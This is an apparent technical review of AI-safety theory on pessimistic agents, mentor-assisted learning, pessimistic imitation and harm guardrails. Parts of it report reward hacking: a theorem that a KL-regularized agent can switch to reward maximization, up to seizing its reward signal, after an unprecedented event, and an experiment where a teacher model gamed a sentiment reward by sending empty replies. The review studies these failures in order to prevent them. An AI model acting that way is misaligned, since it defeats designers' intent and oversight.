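As far as Cohen and Hutter know, the only stronger performance standard anyone has met in general environments is eventual optimality, which conflicts with safety. They therefore argue informally that a pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person. An agent with β near 0 plans with its single most probable model, which should be close to optimal, and people fall well short of that. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should keep some of this advantage. For β = 0.99, they tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail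 to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen.

Rohin Shah doubts that this is enough. He compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalize an agent for large effects on the world. He thinks it is unclear, for both, whether a method with no knowledge of human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen had already conceded that an agent with such a high β might only defer.

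The theorem rules out the most extreme version of the objection, because the probability of asking goes to zero at any fixed β. It doesn't show whether the agent becomes independent within a useful time, which probably depends on what the agent is unsure about.

A much more pessimistic agent needs relatively few extra observations to learn a pattern that shows up in its data. Suppose each observation is twice as likely if the pattern is real as it is if the pattern is a coincidence. Starting from even odds, the agent needs 7 observations to be 99% sure and only 24 to be 99.99999% sure. An agent with a very high β could still learn that the pump runs better on warm mornings, as long as the mentor runs it on enough of them.

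Baseless fears cause more deferrals. Take the events "somebody acts at step n", with one event for each n. Suppose the copy of the true world for step n has a relative prior weight of 1/(1,000n²), and the true model's weight stays at one half or more. The agent has to defer at step n if that copy is in the plausible set. This happens at each of the first 316 steps if 1 − β is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and at each of the first 31,600 or so if it is 5 × 10⁻¹³. At one step per second, these periods last about five minutes and nearly nine hours. A mentor could tolerate that, but a broad model class contains many other families of baseless fears, and nobody has worked out the total number of deferrals.

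The agent has the most trouble with useful actions that nobody has tried. Suppose opening a certain valve would double the town's supply. At a high enough β, the agent won't open the valve until the mentor has done so, even if its best model correctly predicts the gain. The town never benefits if the mentor never thinks of it. So the agent seems likelier to outdo its mentor by choosing better among things the mentor already does, as with the coin, than by inventing something. That could still be valuable in a job that people do inconsistently. But Cohen and Hutter argue for the agent's usefulness using β = 0.99, and the safety guarantee often needs a β much closer to 1.

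### An advisor who is never reckless

Researchers have proved rates for more restricted worlds. In Kosoy's setting, called delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act itself or let an advisor choose the action, and it then sees what the advisor did and which state followed. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The agent knows the reward of each state.

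Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane" under every hypothesis. This means the advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

The agent divides its time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

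Suppose the agent gives even odds to a sound pipe and a weak one. The advisor presses *boost* one time in ten if the pipe is sound and never if it is weak. Whenever the agent draws the sound-pipe hypothesis, it wants to press *boost*, but the advisor would never press it if the pipe were weak, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses *boost*, the agent knows the pipe is sound. Each time the advisor presses *normal* instead, the sound-pipe hypothesis loses some weight. With a threshold of 5%, the agent discards it after 28 such delegations and presses *normal* from then on. If the pipe is in fact sound, there is a 5% chance that this happens and the agent permanently misses the higher reward.

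Let H be 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the agent's planning horizon in steps. Kosoy proves that, for large H, total regret is at most of order $H^{3/4}$ and, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. If H is 100 million, these orders are a million and 100. Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible policy, so the agent can greatly outperform its advisor. For example, in a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane, but an agent that always delegated to that advisor would keep losing reward.

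The omitted factors are large. Both bounds grow at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, the regret bound is uninformative until H is at least around 10¹², because below that it exceeds the maximum possible regret. The designer also has to tune the algorithm to a particular γ in advance. Without an advisor, no algorithm can guarantee low regret even with two hypotheses, as the example of the pump's two possible pipes showed.

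### Multiplying the chances of survival

A list of 100 possible worlds is too short for most real tasks, and real situations rarely repeat exactly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list and the Bayesian posterior. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either picks an action or asks the mentor. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T rounds. An agent that takes a 99.9% safe action 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of surviving.

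Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The agent never sees its payoffs. Its only feedback is what the mentor would do, which it learns only when it asks.

To use advice from one input at another, the agent needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the payoff of action a at input x, and $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that, for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

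$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Following the mentor's advice for a nearby situation can therefore cost only a little.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks questions in only a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1. Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and draws inputs from it at random. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. The mentor always picks the safe action, but learning which action is safe in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

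With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a million rounds, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of survival is about 0.001%, while the mentor is certain to survive. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that always guessed would have about an 88% chance of survival. The proof therefore uses more sections than the agent can ask about, but far fewer than there are rounds.

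The construction also requires an unpredictable mentor, whose policy could be any combination of safe actions across the sections. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting the possible policies. They assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension d. With two actions, d is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of choices. For "press *boost* above some temperature, otherwise *normal*", d is 1, because no cut-off gives *boost* on a cold day and *normal* on a warmer one. The inputs must also be spread out, with no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If the class satisfies a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose the inputs freely.

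The algorithm keeps weights on a finite list of policies that approximates the class. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer, which limits how often the agent makes a mistake. In each round it draws a policy according to these weights and looks up that policy's action for the current input. It then finds the closest earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, which limits how bad any one mistake can be.

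In the version with spread-out inputs, expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For inputs with one dimension and a million rounds, the powers of T are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With ten dimensions they are about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent would be asking in most rounds even before the other factors.

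Like the theorem about unprecedented events, this result doesn't require anyone to define the catastrophe for the agent. Since the agent never sees its payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. But the result depends heavily on that assumption. If every action except the mentor's were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that success is then impossible, even with a finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs.

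### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The 2024 model leaves out reward, so its agent may avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. Plaut and colleagues add reward in the 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics. There, the agent faces a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and no resets, and its actions determine which states it reaches.

They compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. This is stricter than the comparison used for the pessimistic agent. If the agent bursts the pipe at the first step and the mentor would not have, the agent keeps accumulating regret for the rest of the run.

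Plaut and colleagues bound this regret by splitting it into two parts. The first is how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, assuming the mentor's actions are taken in both. The second is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. If an algorithm's total regret in the catastrophe model, now measured by summing payoffs, is at most R for every suitable payoff function, then each loss from the agent's actions is small and the agent's states stay close in distribution to the mentor's, so the regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R.

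R itself shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

With one dimension, this power is about 31,600 after a million steps. That is fewer questions than the 100,000 in the 2024 bound, but the regret from catastrophes shrinks more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$. With ten dimensions, the power is about 534,000, and the average loss per step would not fall to 0.1 until around 10²² steps, even ignoring the other factors.

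Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states with irreversible errors, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The rates are slow, and the agent has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations. They suggest that demonstrations at the start could greatly reduce how many questions the agent asks, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

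### What the mentor must be trusted with

The four designs rely on their mentors in different ways.

| Work | What the agent comes to match | What the mentor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's value from the agent's current history | Follow some policy in the agent's class, and never cause the feared event |
| Kosoy | The best possible policy | Avoid every trap, and sometimes take the best action, in every state |
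| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's chance of survival | Follow a fixed rule from a known class |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The mentor's total reward from the same start | Follow a fixed rule from a known class |

Kosoy requires the most of the mentor's judgement and gives the strongest guarantee. The requirement is demanding because it applies "in every state", including states that the agent reached by itself and the mentor would never have entered. If the pipe is sound, pressing *boost* is the best action, so a cautious engineer who never presses it does not qualify as an advisor.

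The same engineer would be a suitable mentor in either paper by Plaut and colleagues, neither of which requires an optimal mentor. But the agent is then only as good as the engineer. If the engineer's chance of survival goes to zero over time, the agent can match the engineer even though its own chance goes to zero too. The fixed rule is also a strong assumption about a person, because the engineer must give the same answer whenever the same situation comes up, even when tired.

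Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor who acts partly at random and changes with experience, and their performance result holds even if the mentor is bad. But their safety theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes, and the mentor may make a mistake each time the agent asks. If the pipe is weak and the mentor has a 1% chance of pressing *boost* by accident each turn, the chance of a burst is 13% after the agent asks 14 times, and a burst is almost certain after 2,000. The lack of a bound on the number of questions therefore affects safety as well as the mentor's workload.

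## Pessimistic imitation of a demonstrator

An agent that only imitates its mentor does not need a model of the world, and its designer can limit how often it asks for help. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent in the 2022 paper that introduced the α rule, where they call the mentor the demonstrator. The imitator keeps demonstrator-models, which work like the pessimistic agent's mentor-models, and treats those that pass the α rule as plausible.

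### One step of the imitator

For each action $a$, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to the demonstrator taking it. It then takes the action with exactly that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator spends the remainder, θ, on asking the demonstrator to choose:

$$\theta = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi}\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and π ranges over the plausible models.

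Suppose the pump has the settings *normal*, *divert* and *boost*, and two models of its human operator are plausible.

| | *Normal* | *Divert* | *Boost* | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (weight 0.75) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Second model (weight 0.25) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Weighted average | 0.675 | 0.275 | 0.05 | |
| Imitator's own choices | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total, if the first model is true | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | |

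The last row includes the operator's choices when the imitator asks for help. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would act on the weighted average, so it would press *boost* one time in twenty, even if the operator never does. The pessimistic imitator never presses *boost* on its own while the first model is plausible.

If the imitator asks and the operator presses *boost*, this rules out the first model. The imitator then copies the second model exactly and stops asking. If the operator presses *normal*, the first model's weight rises only to 0.78, so the imitator will probably have to ask again.

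As long as the true model stays in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action by itself. Its probabilities are lower by 0.1 on *normal* and 0.1 on *divert*, and these differences always add up to θ, the probability that it asks. When the imitator rarely asks, its action probabilities must therefore be close to the demonstrator's.

### How fast the questions fall off

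Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true demonstrator-model and $|A|$ the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Apart from the factor $|A|$, this is the earlier bound on the prediction errors of models that pass the α rule. That bound applies to squared errors on data the learner sees. Here the learner sees the demonstrator act only with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ turns the square into a cube.

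The probability of asking therefore goes to zero, and the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$.

This result is stronger than the one for the pessimistic reward-seeking agent, which has no bound on its questions. Cohen and colleagues describe their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments. But the constants are enormous. With ten actions, $w$ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶, and the limit on questions doesn't rule out asking at every step until the imitator has taken that many steps.

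### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

When the imitator asks, the demonstrator chooses, so the demonstrator's own probabilities apply with weight θ. Adding this to the imitator's own choices gives, for every action,

$$P(\text{action, with the imitator running})\le(1+\theta)\,P(\text{action, with the demonstrator alone}),$$

provided that the true model is plausible. In the pump example, *normal* has a total probability of 0.74, which is below 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84.

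These factors multiply over time. If the imitator asks with probability at most 10% for ten steps and at most 1% for the next hundred, any history of those 110 steps is at most about seven times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator alone would then have a chance of at most about seven in a million.

A designer does not know these probabilities in advance and has to rely on the average bound. Let p be an event's probability over the first t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let q be the probability, with the imitator running, that the event happens and the true model never leaves the plausible set. The proof shows that

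$$q\le p\,\exp\left(\left(\frac{t^2 s}{q}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

Cohen and colleagues solve this for q and find that q goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as a power of 1/log(1/p). The bound is loose because the number of questions is limited only on average, so an unlikely event might consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator asks far more questions than usual.

With the value of s above and t = 1,000, guaranteeing that q is at most 1% requires p to be below about 10 to the power of −58 million. No designer could show this for an event that has any chance of happening. But if p is exactly 0, q is 0 too, and the event can happen only if the true model drops out. The chance of that is at most α/w, or 1% with these numbers. So the most useful result in practice seems to be the one about events the demonstrator would never cause, as in Cohen and Hutter's corollary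 about the mentor.

Both results about events assume that the environment and the demonstrator are "fair", meaning that they respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. If townspeople vandalize the pump when they learn that a machine is running it, even a perfect copy of the operator's behaviour will lead to different events.

Under the same assumption, Cohen and colleagues bound how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the imitator is acting. The total grows at most in proportion to $t^{2/3}$, so the average evidence per step goes to zero. The pessimistic agent with the coin-tossing mentor does not satisfy this bound, because its extra heads keep adding to the evidence.

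### What changes when the agent only imitates

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers only the first time an event happens, and only if the agent causes it. The imitator's bound covers any set of histories up to step t. This includes "the pipe bursts more than twice this year", even if the pipe has burst before, and harm that occurs long after the action that caused it. The bound also covers what the demonstrator does when asked, such as a routine press that bursts the pipe because the pressure has built up.

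The complexity of the event does not matter either. The imitator does not need a world-model that copies the true world but stops giving reward when the event happens, so no program has to detect the event. The realizability assumption also applies only to the demonstrator's policy, so the pipes can follow any rule. But the model class still has to contain a person's behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

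They also argue that their result suits harms with no upper limit. Earlier theory of imitation assumes a bounded loss, under which raising an event's probability from 1% to 2% is about as bad as raising it from nearly 0 to 1%. But people keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%, so an event that a careful demonstrator makes extremely unlikely may be far worse than one that happens occasionally. Their bound accounts for this because it depends on the demonstrator's probability for the event.

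In exchange, the imitator doesn't try to improve on the operator. If the operator bursts the pipe one year in ten, the imitator isn't designed to do so less often. The pessimistic agent can at least choose the better of two actions its mentor takes.

### Why the imitator needs no fresh start

Most theory of imitation divides learning into repeated episodes that start the same way. Cohen and colleagues compare a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car. They also describe an imitator that emails a software company's clients. Nobody can restart a damaged relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate all the clients' needs.

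An early mistake can lead the imitator into situations the demonstrator never showed it, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, for the simplest method, the bound on errors grows with the square of the episode's length. Further episodes help because they let the imitator return and correct itself.

The pessimistic imitator does not depend on a second attempt. Whenever it acts by itself, the demonstrator would have taken the same action with at least the same probability, given the same history. It therefore stays close to the histories the demonstrator could have produced, and when it does reach something new, it can ask the demonstrator immediately. It never stops learning, so its training data never stops matching its situation. Cohen writes in his thesis that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously shown that an imitation learner exists for an environment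 that never resets.

### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent gives a yes or no on four features: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and suitability for Instagram. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 12 such probabilities to learn, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrator-models.

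A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and 20 random seeds, the imitator asked the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Most steps had no request and nothing to learn. The imitator asked on roughly 4% of the approximately 12,300 steps that had a request.

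Cohen and colleagues print the posterior at step 1,000 of one run, which shows how cautious this α is. For one combination of features for the second client, the model with the most weight gives a probability of 2/9. The plausible models give probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9, and the imitator uses the lowest. These lowest probabilities sum to about 0.37 over all 16 combinations, so the imitator would still ask the demonstrator about roughly 63% of this client's requests, even though the leading model is already almost certainly right about this client.

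If all the models start with equal weight, the chance that the true one ever drops out is at most about 5 in a billion. The theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is around 10⁵⁰, so it cannot account for the imitator asking fewer than 500 times. The task is also easy, because the same three situations recur and the class contains the true model. The experiment has no ordinary Bayesian imitator for comparison, so we can't tell how much pessimism contributed to keeping the clients.

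### Adding reward to an imitator

Designers who want an agent to outperform its demonstrator often start with an imitator, called the base policy, and train it further to earn reward. They discourage strange behaviour with KL regularization. The penalty is the relative entropy from the agent's policy π to the base policy β, also called the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

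The penalty is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An agent that is certain to take an action incurs a penalty of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability that the base policy takes that action. A penalty of 10 nats is therefore enough for the agent to be certain to take an action that the base policy takes with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues say that all leading language models at the time were trained with this penalty, using a base policy that predicts human text.

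The infinite penalty for actions the demonstrator would never take can become finite when the base policy is only an imitation. In the pump example, the Bayesian imitator presses *boost* with probability 0.05 because it cannot yet rule out the second model. An agent that always presses *boost* at this step has a divergence of only 3 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from an operator who never presses *boost* would be infinite.

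An agent that copies the Bayesian imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but it is still infinitely far from such an operator. Training can bring the imitator close to the demonstrator in the sense that it gives a reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator does, but it may still give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do.

### Switching goals after an unprecedented event

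Cohen and colleagues prove that more data does not remove this weakness. Their imitator uses the class of all computable models, with the usual prior based on program length. For any demonstrator-model ν and any event E that has not yet happened, the class also contains an altered version ν′ that acts like ν until E happens, then acts to maximize reward.

The ratio of the two versions' weights stays fixed until E happens, as it does for the true world and its copy in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. In that proof, the copy protects the agent because the agent takes the minimum value across its models, so a single model can rule out a plan. A Bayesian imitator averages its models instead, so after E it must give some probability to maximizing reward.

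The size of that probability depends on how many bits the alteration takes. If it takes Δ bits, the altered versions together hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. Once E happens, a reward-maximizing policy therefore costs at most Δ ln 2 nats. More precisely, write $K$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ for the reward function, and $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the Bayesian mixture of models gives to the history so far. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy has an expected value above $v$ and a total divergence of at most

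$$\left[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\right]\ln 2.$$

The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit. The constant d covers the code for a planning search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The term with $v\,\xi(h)$ specifies when the search's plan is good enough. Because $v$ can be any value below the maximum, one can often choose it to keep this term small, but this gives up some reward.

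The limit applies to the agent's whole remaining life. Suppose that after the first frost, altered models with a combined weight of 1/1,000 predict that the operator will press *boost* forever, while the others rule out any press. The agent's first press uses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of the limit. The base policy predicts from the full record, which now includes that press, so it assigns probability 1 to *boost* from then on, and the next million presses use none of the limit.

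A limit on the average divergence per action would barely constrain this switch. Even if Δ is 200 bits, the switch adds 139 nats of divergence, or about 0.00014 nats per action over a million actions. The agent can also imitate the base policy while it waits for a suitable event, which adds no divergence. The earlier result shows that simple unprecedented events keep occurring, so the threshold for a safe divergence budget rises extremely slowly with more data.

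The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can incur only a small penalty for diverging from the imitator. Whether that is bad depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with rewards that differ from what the designers want, where earning nearly the maximum would mean, for example, taking control of the reward signal. They also use an idealized imitator that is impossible to run in practice.

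Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 could have a 1% chance of following a plan that the demonstrator never would, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely.

### A teacher that says nothing

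To look for the same effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a predictive model without further training, played the student and was also the base policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

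The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. The agent ignored a weaker penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger one kept it from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed budget for the whole conversation. Three training runs used a budget of 20 nats and four used 10, but the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

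With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. Empty replies are short, so more of them fit into the conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more still. The teacher used much of its 20 nats at the start. Once both sides had fallen silent, more silence was likely under the base policy, so staying silent used few additional nats. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy but succeeded less often.

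GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher was more than 10 nats from human behaviour even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates humans. Reducing the divergence per token did not make the teacher more normal. When they doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the share of empty responses stayed about the same with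 10 nats and rose with 20.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour the demonstrators would not show while keeping a small KL divergence from their imitator. It does not test the theorem's explanation that this behaviour is simple because "maximize reward" has a short description, since silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. The harm was also mild, and no special event triggered the switch to silence.

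### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian base policy with the pessimistic imitator. While the true demonstrator-model is plausible, the pessimistic imitator gives every action at most its true probability. Smaller probabilities in the denominator make the divergence larger, so for every policy π,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator}).$$

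Any agent that stays within its budget when measured against the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within that budget when measured against the demonstrator. In the pump example, always pressing *normal* uses 0.51 nats of the budget measured against the pessimistic imitator and 0.36 nats measured against an operator who follows the first model. Pressing *boost* exceeds any finite budget in both cases.

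They describe this as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The pessimistic policy allows only what every plausible model allows, whereas the Bayesian base policy allows anything that cannot be ruled out.

In the pump example, the pessimistic probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the penalty is at least 0.22 nats however the agent chooses its action. If the plausible models agreed on no action, every action would have an infinite penalty. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally it then asks the demonstrator. Giving unfinished histories a value of 0 encourages the agent to act when it can.

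A budget of 10 nats would still let the agent do with certainty something the demonstrator does once in 22,000 times, so the protection is absolute only against actions the demonstrator would never take. Nobody has tested the proposal experimentally, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator at this scale.

### Objections and neighbouring designs

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results they could not demonstrate how to achieve, and could sensibly reward an agent for curing malaria even if some of its steps would never have occurred to them. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that their approach may limit what a superhuman system could achieve.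 They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

A third commenter compared the silent teacher to an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to mislead a classifier, and suggested checking behaviour at several scales. Each empty line may be ordinary under the base policy, but a summary such as "the teacher never answers" would not be. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

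Real imitators can also fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became more certain of their predictions instead of less. The KL penalty grows with the inverse square of the predicted spread, so a spread 100 times smaller makes the penalty for the same deviation about 10,000 times larger. This penalty pulls the agent towards poor guesses and makes its training slow and unstable.

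Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a base policy that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, and their agents learned considerably better. They wanted efficient learning, which benefits from giving the agent more freedom in unfamiliar states. But if the reward is flawed, the agent in the KL theorem exploits that same freedom. Even when a base policy represents its uncertainty accurately, designers still have to decide how the agent should respond to that uncertainty.

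*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward estimate instead. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward that a second model has learned from human judgements. Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with a pessimistic one. This suggests that the penalty partly makes up for overestimated rewards. However, the result is based on win rates on ordinary prompts, which do not measure the risk after an unprecedented event.

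*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a design closer to the pessimistic imitator. It combines k existing generative models, producing an output when enough of them agree and abstaining otherwise. Its risk is provably comparable to the average risk of the safest s models, where the designer chooses s. This replaces the assumption that one model is exactly right with the assumption that some group of s models is safe. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues find that the method often abstains, which makes it less useful, and that it becomes highly vulnerable when an attacker manipulates the unsafe models.

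## Bounding the probability of harm before each action

The pessimistic imitator is safe because it stays close to what a demonstrator would do. A designer can instead let an agent plan freely and have a separate program check each action before the agent takes it. Bengio and colleagues study such a program, which they call a guardrail, in the 2024 paper that adopts the α rule. For each proposed action, the guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the limit exceeds a threshold C. The guardrail doesn't propose actions and has no reward of its own.

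The calculation uses a class of world-models, which Bengio and colleagues call theories. Each theory predicts harm as well as observations. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the action bursts the pipe.

### Why a vote can miss the correct expert

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm gives each member an equal vote. This works if the majority agrees with the correct member, but it can fail otherwise.

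Suppose nine of ten members assign a 1% probability to *boost* bursting the pipe, and the tenth assigns 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a guardrail that uses the average and has a limit of C = 10% allows the action. If the tenth member is correct, the real risk is nine times the limit. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate rejects *boost*, and it never underestimates the risk, because the correct member is one of the ten.

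It also rejects *boost* if the tenth member is wrong, which is nine times as likely as the tenth member being right. If all ten are equally likely to be right, 9.9% is a sensible probability for a burst, and someone who accepts risks of up to 10% could reasonably go ahead. The highest estimate is for a designer who wants the stricter guarantee that no approved action has a risk above 10% under the true theory.

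Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs the posterior weights to decide which ones to take seriously.

### The bound for independent data

Let D be the data so far and x the proposed action together with its circumstances. A theory τ has prior weight w(τ) and posterior weight w(τ | D), and given D, it assigns x a probability of harm $h_\tau(x)$. The true theory is τ*.

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau(x)$, which favours theories that are both plausible and alarming. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there is a time after which

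$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\le h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$$

for every x. They assume that the class is countable, that no two theories are the same distribution, and that the true theory has positive prior weight.

Under these assumptions, from some point on, the true theory always has more weight than any other. $\tilde\tau$ then has at least as large a product of weight and harm probability as the true theory but no more weight, so its harm probability must be at least as high. For example, if the true theory has weight 0.6 and gives harm a probability of 0.2, its product is 0.12. Another theory with weight 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.9 has a product of 0.27, so the guardrail uses 0.9.

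The bound can fail while the true theory has less weight than a rival. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.1 and gives a harm probability of 0.9, while the rival has weight 0.9 and gives a harm probability of 0.2. The products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the guardrail uses the rival's harm probability. Its risk estimate is 20% for an action whose real risk is 90%.

The theorem gives no time by which this danger ends. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by the relative entropy of the true theory from its rival. This relative entropy is small when the theories differ only about rare events. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 226 observations when distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, and about 1,500 when distinguishing a 1% daily risk of a pipe bursting from a 2% risk.

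The rule can also be extremely cautious about safe actions. If the true theory gives an action a harm probability of exactly 0, the product of its weight and that probability is 0, however large the weight. Suppose the only theory that gives the action any chance of harm has a weight of one in a trillion and puts the probability of disaster at 100%. Its product is the largest, so the guardrail reports a risk of 100%.

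If the true theory is missing from the class, the theory with the most weight may keep changing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. Each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If *boost* were dangerous under one theory and nearly safe under the other, the guardrail's verdict would keep changing.

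### Two bounds for dependent data

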